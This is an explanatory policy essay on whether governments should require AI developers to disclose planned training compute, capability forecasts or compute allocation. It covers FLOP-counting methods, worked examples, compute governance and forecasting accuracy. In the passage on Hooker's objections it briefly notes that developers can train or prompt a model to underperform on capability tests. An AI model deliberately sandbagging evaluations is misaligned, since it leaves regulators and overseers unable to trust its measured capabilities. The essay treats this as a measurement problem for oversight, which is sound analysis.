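# Planned training compute as the checkable part of forward-looking AI disclosure

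## Compute plans, capability forecasts and how training compute is counted

In AI policy, forward-looking disclosure means that a developer tells a government about models it has not built yet. A regulator can ask the developer for a *compute plan* or a *capability forecast*. A compute plan sets out how much computing power (*compute*) the developer intends to use, on what hardware and when. A capability forecast sets out what the developer expects its future models to be able to do, and by when.

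A capability forecast comes closer than a compute plan to what a regulator wants to know. If a company expects that by next December its model will do a week of a software engineer's work unaided, a government can start preparing for that. A plan to run 100,000 chips from March to June specifies only the equipment and dates, and somebody still has to work out what sort of model it will produce. But other people can check the plan, which matters because companies' own reports may not be reliable. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) warn in *Governing Through the Cloud* that AI companies have growing incentives to obscure the results they report.

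For disclosure purposes, a statement is *checkable* if someone other than the developer already holds, before the model exists, a record that would contradict the statement if it were false. A developer's internal test results might contradict its public forecast, but they do not make the forecast checkable because the developer holds them. An outside laboratory's test scores are independent, but the laboratory cannot produce them until the model exists.

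Compute plans can meet both conditions. Many developers rent their *accelerators* (chips for AI workloads, such as GPUs and TPUs) from a *compute provider*, a company that owns data centres. The provider has at least billing information and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to distinguish large-scale training from other work and to estimate how much compute a job used. Suppose a developer tells the regulator that it will rent no more than 20,000 accelerators next year, but its contract with the provider covers 100,000. The contract contradicts the statement months before any training starts. No contract or invoice can contradict a capability forecast in this way. An outsider may find the forecast implausible but can't show that it is wrong until the model exists, and even then can't easily tell a dishonest forecast from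 an honest mistake.

### Pre-training, post-training and inference

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of adjustable numbers, its *parameters*. In *pre-training*, the first and usually the largest phase of training, the model predicts the next fragment of text across trillions of fragments (*tokens*). After each batch, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. *Post-training* follows, and includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the software scores the model's own attempts at a task and adjusts the parameters to favour whatever scored well. *Inference* means running the model, for customers or inside the company, without changing its parameters.

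The phases overlap because a model in reinforcement learning has to generate attempts to be scored, and generating them is inference. Pre-training took 90–99% of training compute when legislators drafted the European Union's AI Act, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* by Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models. Epoch AI says developers have since come to rely heavily on post-training and on data that other models generate. A plan that gives a single figure for "training" therefore has to state which phases the figure covers.

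### Two ways of counting

Training compute is measured as the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for fractions. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, describes two methods of estimating training compute. Developers can use both before a run as well as after it, by putting in expected values for the ones they do not have yet. The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

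C = N × H × U × L

- C is the training compute, in FLOP.
- N is the number of accelerators.
- H is the peak speed of one accelerator, in FLOP per second.
- U is *utilisation*, the share of that peak speed that the workload achieves.
- L is the length of the run, in seconds.

Utilisation is the hardest of these to know in advance. Chips run well below their peak speed because data cannot move through memory and between chips fast enough to keep them busy, and because some calculations have to wait for the results of others. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, give a range of 20–60% for language-model training. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as typical for large runs spread over many chips. Breakdowns matter little. During the training of Meta's Llama 3, a chip failed about every three hours, and Erben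 and colleagues cite an estimate that this reduced utilisation by about 1%.

The parameter-based method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is approximately the number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, which produces a prediction, uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, for two operations. The backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change, takes two calculations, each about as large as the forward pass, and so adds four operations.

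The formula holds for a *dense* model, which uses every parameter on every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token, P must be the number of active parameters. The formula also leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the texts. This omission makes little difference for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model. Erben and colleagues compare 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP from the simple formula with 4.06×10²⁵ from a detailed count, a difference of about 6%.

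The two methods use different inputs, so their estimates can disagree. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* compares them on a few models with enough published detail and finds that they differ by at most a factor of 1.7. Erben and colleagues allow for a gap of up to a factor of two when someone has to guess part of the information. The Commission sets a tighter margin and expects a developer's estimate to be accurate to within 30%. A developer with full logs of its own run can meet that standard, but an outsider who has to guess at the inputs cannot tell whether the developer's estimate is off by 30% or 80%.

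Even estimating training compute to within a factor of two requires a good deal of disclosure. In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) point out that AI companies already have their training-compute figures and could publish them immediately. They add that most publicly used figures are indirect estimates, which can be off by a factor of 30 or more. Epoch AI uses its widest error range, a factor of 31 in either direction, for models such as GPT-4, where it had to rely on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the training run.

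Specialists disagree on which method to prefer, and their choice depends on who is counting. Epoch AI counts operations where it can, because utilisation is hard to guess from outside. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on AI safety standards, also treats the formula as more precise. Erben and colleagues nonetheless recommend the hardware-based method for regulation. Developers may treat parameter and token counts as trade secrets, whereas a compute provider can confirm, at least roughly, how many chips a customer had and for how long. This seems the better reason when someone else will check the plan. However, the hardware-based method counts everything the chips do, and usage logs cannot separate two jobs that share a chip. A regulator who wants to know how much compute went into one technique therefore still needs the parameter-based count.

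### A worked example

Take a plan for 100,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 2.5×10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% utilisation for 100 days. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so

C = 100,000 × (2.5×10¹⁵) × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 8.6×10²⁶ FLOP,

or about 21 times the compute behind Llama 3.1 405B.

The inputs are realistic. The AI company xAI had 100,000 accelerators of an earlier type in one cluster in Memphis by July 2024, and leading training runs usually last two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues. The peak speed is that of NVIDIA's GB200, which SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, a data sheet from a firm that analyses the chip industry, lists at 2.5×10¹⁵ operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format. NVIDIA's specification gives 360×10¹⁵ for a rack of 72 chips, or 5×10¹⁵ each, which is twice as high because it assumes *sparsity*, a mode in which half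 of the parameters in each small block are zero and the chip skips them. The lower figure applies to ordinary dense training. NVIDIA lists the same rack figure for the later GB300, so the example also holds for that chip.

With the chips and dates fixed, utilisation of 20% would give 4.3×10²⁶ FLOP and utilisation of 60% would give 1.3×10²⁷. The number format can matter more. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and both the Commission and the Frontier Model Forum count operations equally at any precision. At 8 bits the GB200's dense peak doubles, and so does the count, to 1.7×10²⁷. The range is much wider for the newer Rubin chip, for which NVIDIA lists dense peaks of 4×10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits, 17.5×10¹⁵ at 8 bits and 35×10¹⁵ at 4 bits. A plan for 100,000 Rubin chips over 100 days at 40% utilisation could therefore imply anywhere from 1.4×10²⁷ to 1.2×10²⁸ FLOP.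 Lower utilisation at the shorter formats might narrow that range, but the total is still very uncertain if a plan lists the chips and dates without the number format.

A regulator can also work backwards from the hardware figure of 8.6×10²⁶ FLOP. Dividing it by six gives the product of parameters and tokens, about 1.44×10²⁶, which would fit a model with 1.44 trillion active parameters and 100 trillion training tokens. If the developer instead describes a model with 500 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, the formula gives 9×10²⁵ FLOP. That is nearly ten times less than the hardware figure, a much larger gap than a factor of two between the methods would explain. Either the chips will spend most of the 100 days on something else, or the developer's statement about the hardware or the model is wrong.

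### One run, total capacity and allocation

The figure of 8.6×10²⁶ FLOP describes a single training run. A company could instead report its total capacity, which is the most computation its chips can do in a given period. Running continuously at peak speed, the 100,000 accelerators in the example could perform about 2.2×10²⁷ operations in 100 days and 7.9×10²⁷ in a year. These totals are the chips' *capacity ceiling* for each period, and the computation a company accurately reports for them cannot exceed it. At a steady 40% utilisation, the chips would perform about 3.2×10²⁷ FLOP in a year, and the training run would account for 27% of that.

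*Compute allocation* is how the total is divided among training, experiments, inference and other uses. In the example, it would cover the other 265 days. One company might use them to serve customers, and another might use them to run thousands of small experiments in search of better training methods. Both would report the same run and the same capacity, although the second might be preparing a much stronger successor model.

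The rules for counting a single model's compute widen the gap between the run and the total. If a developer trains on synthetic data that is not public, the Commission wants it to count the compute used to generate that data, including rejected samples, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps ten has to count all 100. (Erben and colleagues would leave synthetic data out because a developer can reuse it for other models, though they concede that the text of the Act suggests including it.) Developers may omit safety tests, failed experiments and exploratory research that produces only knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum likewise leaves out discarded versions of a model. These exclusions make sense for describing one model, which is the purpose in laws that attach duties to models above a set amount of training compute. But they also mean that a company could report all its training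 runs correctly and still omit most of the compute it uses for research.

There are three main views on what governments should ask AI companies to disclose. The first is that disclosure should center on planned training compute, because it is quantifiable, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. Heim and Koessler (2024) gave these reasons earlier, in *Training Compute Thresholds*, for using compute to select models for scrutiny. The second is that companies should disclose capability forecasts, because governments have to prepare for what models can do, and a given number of operations produces more capability as methods improve. The third is that companies should disclose how they divide all of their compute, because a figure for one training run leaves out the experiments and inference that use the rest of their chips.

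## The case for making planned compute the core of disclosure

The arguments for planned compute come from research on *compute governance*, the use of computing hardware to oversee AI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) rate the inputs to AI development on four properties: whether outsiders can detect the input, whether its owner can keep others from using it, whether anyone can measure it, and whether only a few suppliers provide it. They rate compute high on all four. Data, algorithms and skilled staff rate lower, and the finished model is hard to detect and measure. This is the main reason to ask a developer about its chips instead of what its models will be able to do.

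The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes the same four properties in its June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, and adds that building a leading model requires a great deal of compute. These sources are not fully independent, because the brief cites the paper by Sastry and colleagues, which Lennart Heim co-wrote. Heim is also an author of *Governing Through the Cloud* and of both studies called *Training Compute Thresholds*.

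### Why compute suits a disclosure rule

Anyone with access to a data centre can count its chips, and manufacturers publish how fast each chip runs. There is no comparable way to measure the talent of a research team. Sastry and colleagues mention citation counts, but these are a poor measure because they vary by field and favour older researchers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that even developers cannot reliably verify many properties of their own models, because the methods for examining a model's inner workings are inadequate. The Board thinks, however, that outsiders could verify, today or in the near future, how much compute a developer has and how much of it goes to training.

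Developers also have to estimate their compute before they start, because a leading run occupies tens of thousands of chips and they need to set a budget and reserve the hardware, as Heim and Koessler note. They put the cost of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at about $70 million, assuming that an H100, an NVIDIA accelerator, rents for $1.80 an hour. At the same rate, the plan for 100,000 accelerators and 8.6×10²⁶ FLOP described above would cost about $600 million, though newer chips perform more operations per dollar. A company about to spend that much already has a written plan for the spending, which a regulator can request.

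The spending leaves records with cloud providers, chip suppliers and power companies. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes how a government could use compute providers to check a training run before it begins. A developer would notify its government, or an international body, that it intends to train a highly capable model, and the compute provider would verify the notice before giving the developer access to a large number of chips. This is possible because the provider can refuse access and a chip can't be used by others while one customer is using it, whereas nobody can take back an algorithm once other people have copied it. The Board compares the provider's role to that of airlines, which check passenger lists, and banks, which check identities. However, the check would not be independent if the developer owned the data centres.

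Lying about total compute is difficult or expensive. To understate it, a developer has to keep its provider's records from the regulator or persuade the provider to lie as well. To overstate it convincingly, the developer has to pay for chips it does not need. It could instead report honestly and use less compute to avoid the regulator's attention, but with the same architecture and training methods it would get a weaker model. Heim and Koessler contrast this with benchmark scores, which a developer might be able to adjust without changing the model's capabilities much. They accept that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, but regard this as ordinary progress, not evasion. That may be fair to the developer, but it does not help a regulator who expected a weak model from a small plan and got a strong one. Mislabelling compute is also much easier than hiding it,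 since a developer could declare every chip and describe part of a training run as serving customers.

Few companies would have to report. Epoch AI tracks the compute of five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). From the power capacity OpenAI disclosed for its data centres, Epoch AI calculates that the company has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, and it thinks Anthropic probably had more than a million at the end of 2025. The supply of chips is even more concentrated, with TSMC making about 90% of the most advanced ones. But five reports would leave out much of the world's AI hardware. Google and Meta own about a third of it, and Epoch AI is not sure that their labs use even half of that.

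### Compute or know-how

Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler want compute figures for a different reason. Writing for Our World in Data, a site that publishes data on global problems, they want to find out why AI is improving. Developers improve models by using more compute and by finding better algorithms and designs, which the three call know-how.

More compute requires chips that very few factories make and electricity that local grids sometimes cannot supply. New factories, grid connections and power plants can take years to build, and governments or local residents can delay them. If most recent progress has come from additional compute, these limits could eventually slow it, and some of the more dramatic forecasts would look less likely. Know-how has no comparable limits, so if it accounts for most of the progress, models could keep improving very quickly and governments would have little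 time to react. The article compares this to the Industrial Revolution, when growth from longer working hours was limited by the number of workers and the hours in a day, while growth from better machines had far fewer limits.

Public data cannot settle which explanation is right. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that half of the notable models are missing from the Our World in Data chart because researchers cannot make even a rough estimate of their training compute. Most of the missing models are frontier models. There are almost no estimates for the leading models of the past year, and no company has published a figure for any of them.

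Where estimates exist, a 30-fold error is too large for this purpose. If an estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP could be off by a factor of 30 in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 3.3×10²⁴ to 3×10²⁷ FLOP, a 900-fold range. Heim and Koessler report that the compute of notable training runs grew about fourfold a year, so the range covers nearly five years of growth. Two successive models could have the same estimate even if one used hundreds of times more compute than the other.

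On 4 December 2026, three days before the article appeared, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed a little of this information. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's Claude models, and that most of those released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement in AI to better algorithms. This partly answers the question for one company, but it gives only an upper limit, and the models it covers are not named. A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the largest Claude models may still have used more.

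Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler ask only for disclosure of compute that companies have already used, which can be checked against company logs. A plan can turn out wrong even if the developer was honest, for instance because chips arrived late or a small experiment revealed a better method. A rule requiring plans must therefore also require updates, with reasons for the changes. Still, plans would cover models that a company later abandons or keeps for its own use, which a list of released models would omit. Most importantly, a government would learn of a run before it started.

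Regulators would still need past compute figures to interpret the plans. To judge what a run of 8.6×10²⁶ FLOP is likely to produce, they have to know how capable the developer's earlier models were and how much compute went into them.

### From planned compute to expected capability

Sastry and colleagues think that governments could use information about compute to forecast which developers will matter and what AI will be able to do in the coming years. Such forecasts rely on *scaling laws*, which are measured relationships between the compute used to train a model and its *loss*, the size of its errors when it predicts data. For a single developer's plan, the inference has four premises:

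1. **The plan is true.** The developer intends to use the stated compute and has left nothing out. This is false if it has reserved a second cluster that the plan does not mention.
2. **The developer will carry out the plan.** This is false if the chips arrive four months late, or if managers give half of them to another project.
3. **Compute predicts capability.** An analyst who knows the number of operations can estimate what the model will be able to do. This is false if a new training method gives the same result with a tenth of the compute.
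4. **The counted compute is the compute that matters.** This is false if the plan covers pre-training and most of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning, or from letting the finished model work longer on each problem.

If all four premises are true, a government with the plan knows roughly what kind of model to expect and when. Later sections test each premise. Modest doubts about them compound. If a regulator gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be only 41%.

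How strong the third premise needs to be depends on how the regulator wants to use the plan. Heim and Koessler write that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute a very crude proxy for risk. They would use it only as an initial filter to choose models for closer examination, such as capability tests. Erben and colleagues similarly recommend using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because efficiency gains make it increasingly hard to match a fixed amount of compute to a particular level of capability.

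Compute only has to rank models trained at about the same time to work as a filter of this kind. A government that relied mainly on compute plans for warning would need compute to predict how capable next year's models will be, which is more than the researchers who made the case for compute claim. Erben and colleagues also concede that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, but they still consider training compute the best proxy available before a model's release.

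### Confidentiality

A developer has good reasons to keep a compute plan secret. From a plan for 100,000 accelerators between March and June, a rival could work out roughly when the next model will appear and how much the company is investing in it. Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, add that compute figures show competitors and hostile governments how much they would have to spend to match a model. Secrecy therefore slows the spread of advanced capabilities as well as protecting profits. Even inside a company, only a small group may know some of the details a regulator would ask for. A regulator that collected them from every leading developer would be a uniquely attractive target for spies, and an official who left to join one of the companies would take that knowledge with them.

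Heim and Koessler think that checking compute reveals less than checking a model's capabilities, because a provider can confirm compute without access to the model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, however, warns that basic facts such as the location or capacity of a developer's hardware could expose other strategically sensitive information.

Some developers have recently decided that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the drawbacks. IT之家 reports that McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's figure would hurt the company competitively, but thought the issue had become too important for secrecy. On the same day, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's record of pre-training loss, following OpenAI's example. Kaplan (2026) remarks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs rarely share this kind of data. Anthropic had also reported on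 its compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. None of these disclosures is a plan for a particular run, though, and a plan is more useful to a rival because there is still time to respond to it.

Governments can reduce the harm by limiting who sees a plan, accepting ranges instead of exact figures, and delaying publication. If only the regulator receives the plans, competitors learn nothing from them as long as the regulator's security holds. Espionage remains a danger because the plans are all in one place. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests building verification into the hardware, so that a developer could prove certain facts about a run without revealing the details. Experts' views on a version that rival states could rely on range from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible. For now, protecting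 the plans would depend on the regulator's ordinary information security.

Readers of a plan lose little information when developers report compute in ranges. Suppose one range runs from 3×10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The example plan of 8.6×10²⁶ falls inside it, so a rival learns the figure only to within a factor of about three. Uncertainty about utilisation alone gives the same plan a threefold range, so readers would learn little more from an exact figure. The reported range is also far narrower than the error on an outside estimate.

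Publishing the plan a year late would protect most of the remaining commercially sensitive information. By then the developer will probably have released the model, and a rival could do little with the plan. The delay would barely weaken the Our World in Data argument, since researchers can use last year's figures to separate the effects of compute and know-how.

If only a regulator sees the plans beforehand, the public loses the advance warning. Independent researchers cannot compare the plans with the data centres they see being built, and nobody outside the company and the regulator can object to a run before it starts or find out whether the regulator acted on what it knew. Ritchie complains that hardly anyone beyond the companies and a handful of regulators can tell where AI progress is coming from, and reporting to regulators alone would not change that.

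Withholding the figure from the public would also weaken the regulator's own judgment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment, because the science of loss-of-control risk is young and has no settled methods for measuring the danger. A compute figure is easier to interpret than a safety claim, but inferring capability from compute requires much the same kind of unsettled judgment and would benefit from outside criticism. A government could keep most of that criticism by publishing a range when a run begins and the exact figure after the model's release, though rivals would then know roughly how large the next model would be.

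## The case for requiring capability forecasts

Officials cannot tell from the planned 8.6×10²⁶ FLOP described above how to prepare for the resulting model. If the model will be good at breaking into hospital networks, they should be warning software vendors now. If it will be good at guiding a novice through growing a pathogen, they should be talking to the companies that sell synthetic DNA.

The developer is better placed to know which of these to expect. It chose the training data, it knows which skills its reinforcement learning will reward, and it may already have trained smaller versions of the model. It also has its own reasons to forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that having a sense of a model's capabilities before training can improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment, and it describes predictions the company had made for that purpose. If other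 developers do the same, a rule requiring forecasts would mostly cover work they already do.

### Hooker's objections and the replies

Much of the argument against relying on compute comes from Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). The essay is about rules that single out models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute, such as 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in a 2023 US executive order. Hooker headed the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, and Cohere For AI's *The Limits of Thresholds* is a shorter version of the argument for policymakers. Erben and colleagues reply to five of Hooker's objections in a study for the Joint Research Centre. Most of the objections apply to compute plans as well.

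Hooker's main objection is that more compute no longer reliably produces a better model. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, the average of the best daily scores among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from 39% to 77% in two years. Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look because they are based on parameters rather than compute, and a small model trained on a lot of text may have used more compute than its size suggests.

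Erben and colleagues accept that smaller models will catch up with older, larger ones, but answer that the AI Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold because of its capabilities or impact. This defends the Act well, but it doesn't help a rule that covers only compute plans, which would have no such alternative. The Commission also has to find out what a model can do before it can designate it on those grounds.

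Another objection is that training compute leaves out much of what improves a model, such as cleaner data, access to tools, and fine-tuning on the answers of a stronger model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) also warns that enough inference could make a model below a threshold as powerful as those above it. Erben and colleagues reply that regulators can adjust the threshold as data and methods improve. They treat inference as a matter for the companies that deploy models. But an adjusted threshold reflects progress across the industry. If one developer has found a much better dataset, only that developer can warn the regulator about the result.

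The same compute figure can also mean different things in different fields. Models of biological sequences need much less compute than language models, so the executive order gave them a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. Hooker points out that the model xTrimoPGLM exceeded this threshold sixfold without clearly posing more risk than its predecessors. A developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data to less than half of the training set, even if the model learned to work with biological sequences.

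Hooker also objects that nobody has justified 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP over any other number, and that a fixed number soon goes out of date. The two sides nearly agree on these points. Hooker would examine the top 5–10% of each year's models, ranked on an index of several measures. Erben and colleagues, who would use compute only to identify the leading models, want a permanent expert body to keep revising the cut-off. Either approach could determine which companies must file a plan, but neither would help a regulator interpret it.

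The fifth objection concerns measurement. The laws did not specify how to count operations in unusual designs, and Hooker would count every part of a mixture-of-experts model, while Erben and colleagues count only the active parts. Erben and colleagues answer that the hardware-based method gives a consistent count for any design. Capability forecasts have measurement problems too. Erben and colleagues note that benchmark scores change with a prompt's wording, and that developers can train or prompt a model to underperform.

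Hooker also argues that researchers are bad at predicting which specific abilities will appear at a given scale. This argument matters most for forecasts and gets no separate reply. Scaling laws work for loss, but results on particular tasks are inconsistent, and researchers often fit the laws to fewer than 100 models. Policymakers want precise predictions over long periods, where extrapolation is weakest. There are exceptions, and Hooker cites evidence that code generation has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute. Erben and colleagues concede much of this elsewhere in their study, writing that compute can predict average performance over many tasks but is unreliable for individual ones.

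This is a strong argument against inferring capabilities from a compute plan. But it also counts against capability forecasts, because developers use scaling laws to make those too. Hooker proposes measuring models with tests chosen for specific risks, such as help with biological weapons, rather than forecasting their capabilities. Erben and colleagues object that nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists. Heim and Koessler think it is misguided to argue over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds, and would use capability thresholds as a supplement. Forecasts could also be a useful supplement, but only if developers can make them reasonably accurate.

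### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's researchers began by predicting GPT-4's final loss. They trained smaller models by the same method, none with more than 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve to the results:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

- L is the loss after training.
- C is the training compute.
- a, b and c are constants that the researchers estimated from the smaller models. Since b is negative, loss falls as compute grows, towards a minimum of c.

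OpenAI measured loss on its own code, which was not in the training data. It predicted this loss shortly after the training run started, without using any of the run's partial results, and the prediction was highly accurate.

A regulator can't do much with a figure for loss, which does not translate directly into tasks. The researchers' other prediction was closer to a capability. HumanEval is a benchmark on which models write short Python functions, and the *pass rate* is the share of attempts that work. Using models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute, they fitted a second curve:

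−mean(log(pass rate)) = αC⁻ᵏ

Here α and k are positive constants, and the mean is over the problems. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, which corresponds to a pass rate of 100%. For example, if the right-hand side is 3 for a model with a thousandth of the planned compute, the typical pass rate is about 5%. If each tenfold increase in compute reduces the right-hand side by 20%, it will be 1.54 at full scale, for a pass rate of 22%. If each increase reduces it by 25% instead, the pass rate will be 28%. In this example, a moderate error in the estimated rate of improvement shifts the forecast by six percentage points.

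Before GPT-4 finished training, the researchers set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered predictions of how the model would perform on each group. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for the other five, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

For a regulator, the omitted problems are more important. The method works only if the smaller models solve a problem at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. It can therefore forecast improvement at tasks that existing models do badly, but not whether a new model will do something they can't do at all. A government worried about a new ability to design weapons needs the second kind of forecast.

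OpenAI also found that performance on some tasks was hard to predict. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on these tasks, so extending the trend would have suggested that GPT-4 would do worse still. Instead, GPT-4 reversed the trend on one of them, Hindsight Neglect, in which a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of its outcome.

Even the format of a test can make its scores hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes this difficulty in multiple-choice tests to the probability that models assign to wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 40%. It scores a point if it divides the other 60% evenly among the wrong answers, because the right answer is then its top choice, but it scores nothing if it puts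 45% on one of them. A forecaster who correctly predicts the 40% therefore still can't tell whether the model will score the point.

OpenAI planned to register predictions for various capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. Yet it withheld GPT-4's training compute, and its graphs show the compute of the smaller models only as a fraction of GPT-4's. So a developer can publish a capability forecast while keeping its compute secret. But compute is an input to both formulas, so a regulator who wants to check how the developer reached its forecast will also need the compute plan.

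### How accurate outside forecasts have been

Forecasters outside the companies have to extrapolate from public test scores. Owen (2024) modelled scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, as a function of training compute. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* that Owen could predict the aggregate score but not performance on individual tasks.

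Pimpale and colleagues compared six forecasting methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They divided the models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the oldest group and used it to predict the next. They then added that group to the data and repeated the process for the later groups. Two methods predicted benchmark scores directly from training compute or release date. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability. This was either a single number summarising a model's scores on other benchmarks or its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two answers.

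The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for the leading models, in percentage points.

| Method | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct to the benchmark score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the summary of other benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best method, which used release date rather than compute, missed by about eight points. Release date works well because it reflects better algorithms as well as growing compute. But it gives the same forecast for every leading model released in the same month, so a government can't use it to see that one company is about to pull ahead. The errors may also be larger in practice. Pimpale and colleagues had few leading models to test on, and some of their test periods lasted only two months, so they have little evidence about forecasts over a year or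 more.

They then forecast how well *agents*, models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, would perform in January 2026. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, they predicted that agents would fix 54% with a simple set-up and 87% with the best one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the bugs with their simple tools and instructions, and 62% with the best public ones. A forecast of a benchmark score therefore means little unless it specifies the tools and how much effort testers will put into getting good results.

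Their forecasts for AI research were the least certain. They expected agents to match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, around December 2026, but their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. A government could do little with a range of nearly eight years. They also warned that their methods did not account for the growing use of inference compute, so progress might be faster than they forecast.

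New training methods can invalidate a forecast even over a few months. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested methods for estimating the capabilities of models half a year newer than the ones used for calibration. One method, in which judges compared transcripts of two models at work, held up well for more capable open-weight models but underestimated the mathematical ability of the reasoning models of early 2025, which work through a problem at length before answering. The judges also had transcripts from the new models, which nobody has before training. The companies building reasoning models knew they had changed the training method, while outsiders had to discover it from the results, which is a good reason to get forecasts from developers.

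### OpenAI's dated goals

OpenAI has set two goals that resemble capability forecasts. In September 2026 it said it had reached the first, an "automated research intern". The second is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Because the second goal has a date, people can check in April 2028 whether OpenAI met it, provided they agree on what counts as an automated AI researcher.

The term "research intern" leaves a lot of room for disagreement. It could describe a system that completes half of the tasks a supervisor gives it, or one that completes nine in ten. The system might run experiments well but choose them poorly. OpenAI set the goal and then announced that it had met it. To check this, an outside judge would need access to the tasks, the records of the system's work, and perhaps models that OpenAI has not released.

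A goal also doesn't include a probability of success. A company can honestly adopt the goal of building an automated researcher by March 2028 whether it thinks its chance of success is 30% or 90%. A government would want to prepare much more urgently if the company's estimate were 90%.

OpenAI could turn its goal into a forecast that others can score. It might give a 60% probability that by 31 March 2028 one of its systems will complete, without human help, at least 80 of 100 research projects that would each take an experienced researcher a month. An independent panel would choose the projects, keep them secret until the test and judge the results. The forecast would also have to set limits on the system's tools, time and spending, or OpenAI could argue about them afterwards.

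### Making forecasts partly checkable

Cotra complains that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Forecasts with defined tests and stated probabilities would avoid that problem, because a regulator could score them later. A common measure is the *Brier score*, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A developer that gives its model an 80% chance of passing a test scores 0.04 if the model passes and 0.64 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and a developer gets the lowest expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes.

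One score is weak evidence, since unlikely things sometimes happen. A developer that released three models a year and made ten forecasts for each would have 30 scores after a year. But those scores would not be independent, because one unexpected improvement in training could make all ten forecasts for a model inaccurate.

A regulator could test a developer's forecasting ability sooner with *prediction evaluations*, which Chan proposed in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024). The developer submits a model and its test results. The regulator then prepares new tests of the same general kind and describes them to the developer's staff, who predict whether the model will succeed at each one. The staff are supervised so that they cannot run the tests themselves, and the regulator checks their predictions against the results. If only about half of these yes-or-no predictions are right,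 the staff probably do not understand how the model will behave in new situations, and the regulator could require more testing before release.

Chan's proposal applies to a model that already exists. Erben and colleagues suggest using prediction evaluations to find out whether developers understand, before full training begins, how their models will behave. The developer could test its smaller models, predict the results for the full-sized one, and leave the predictions with the regulator until training ends.

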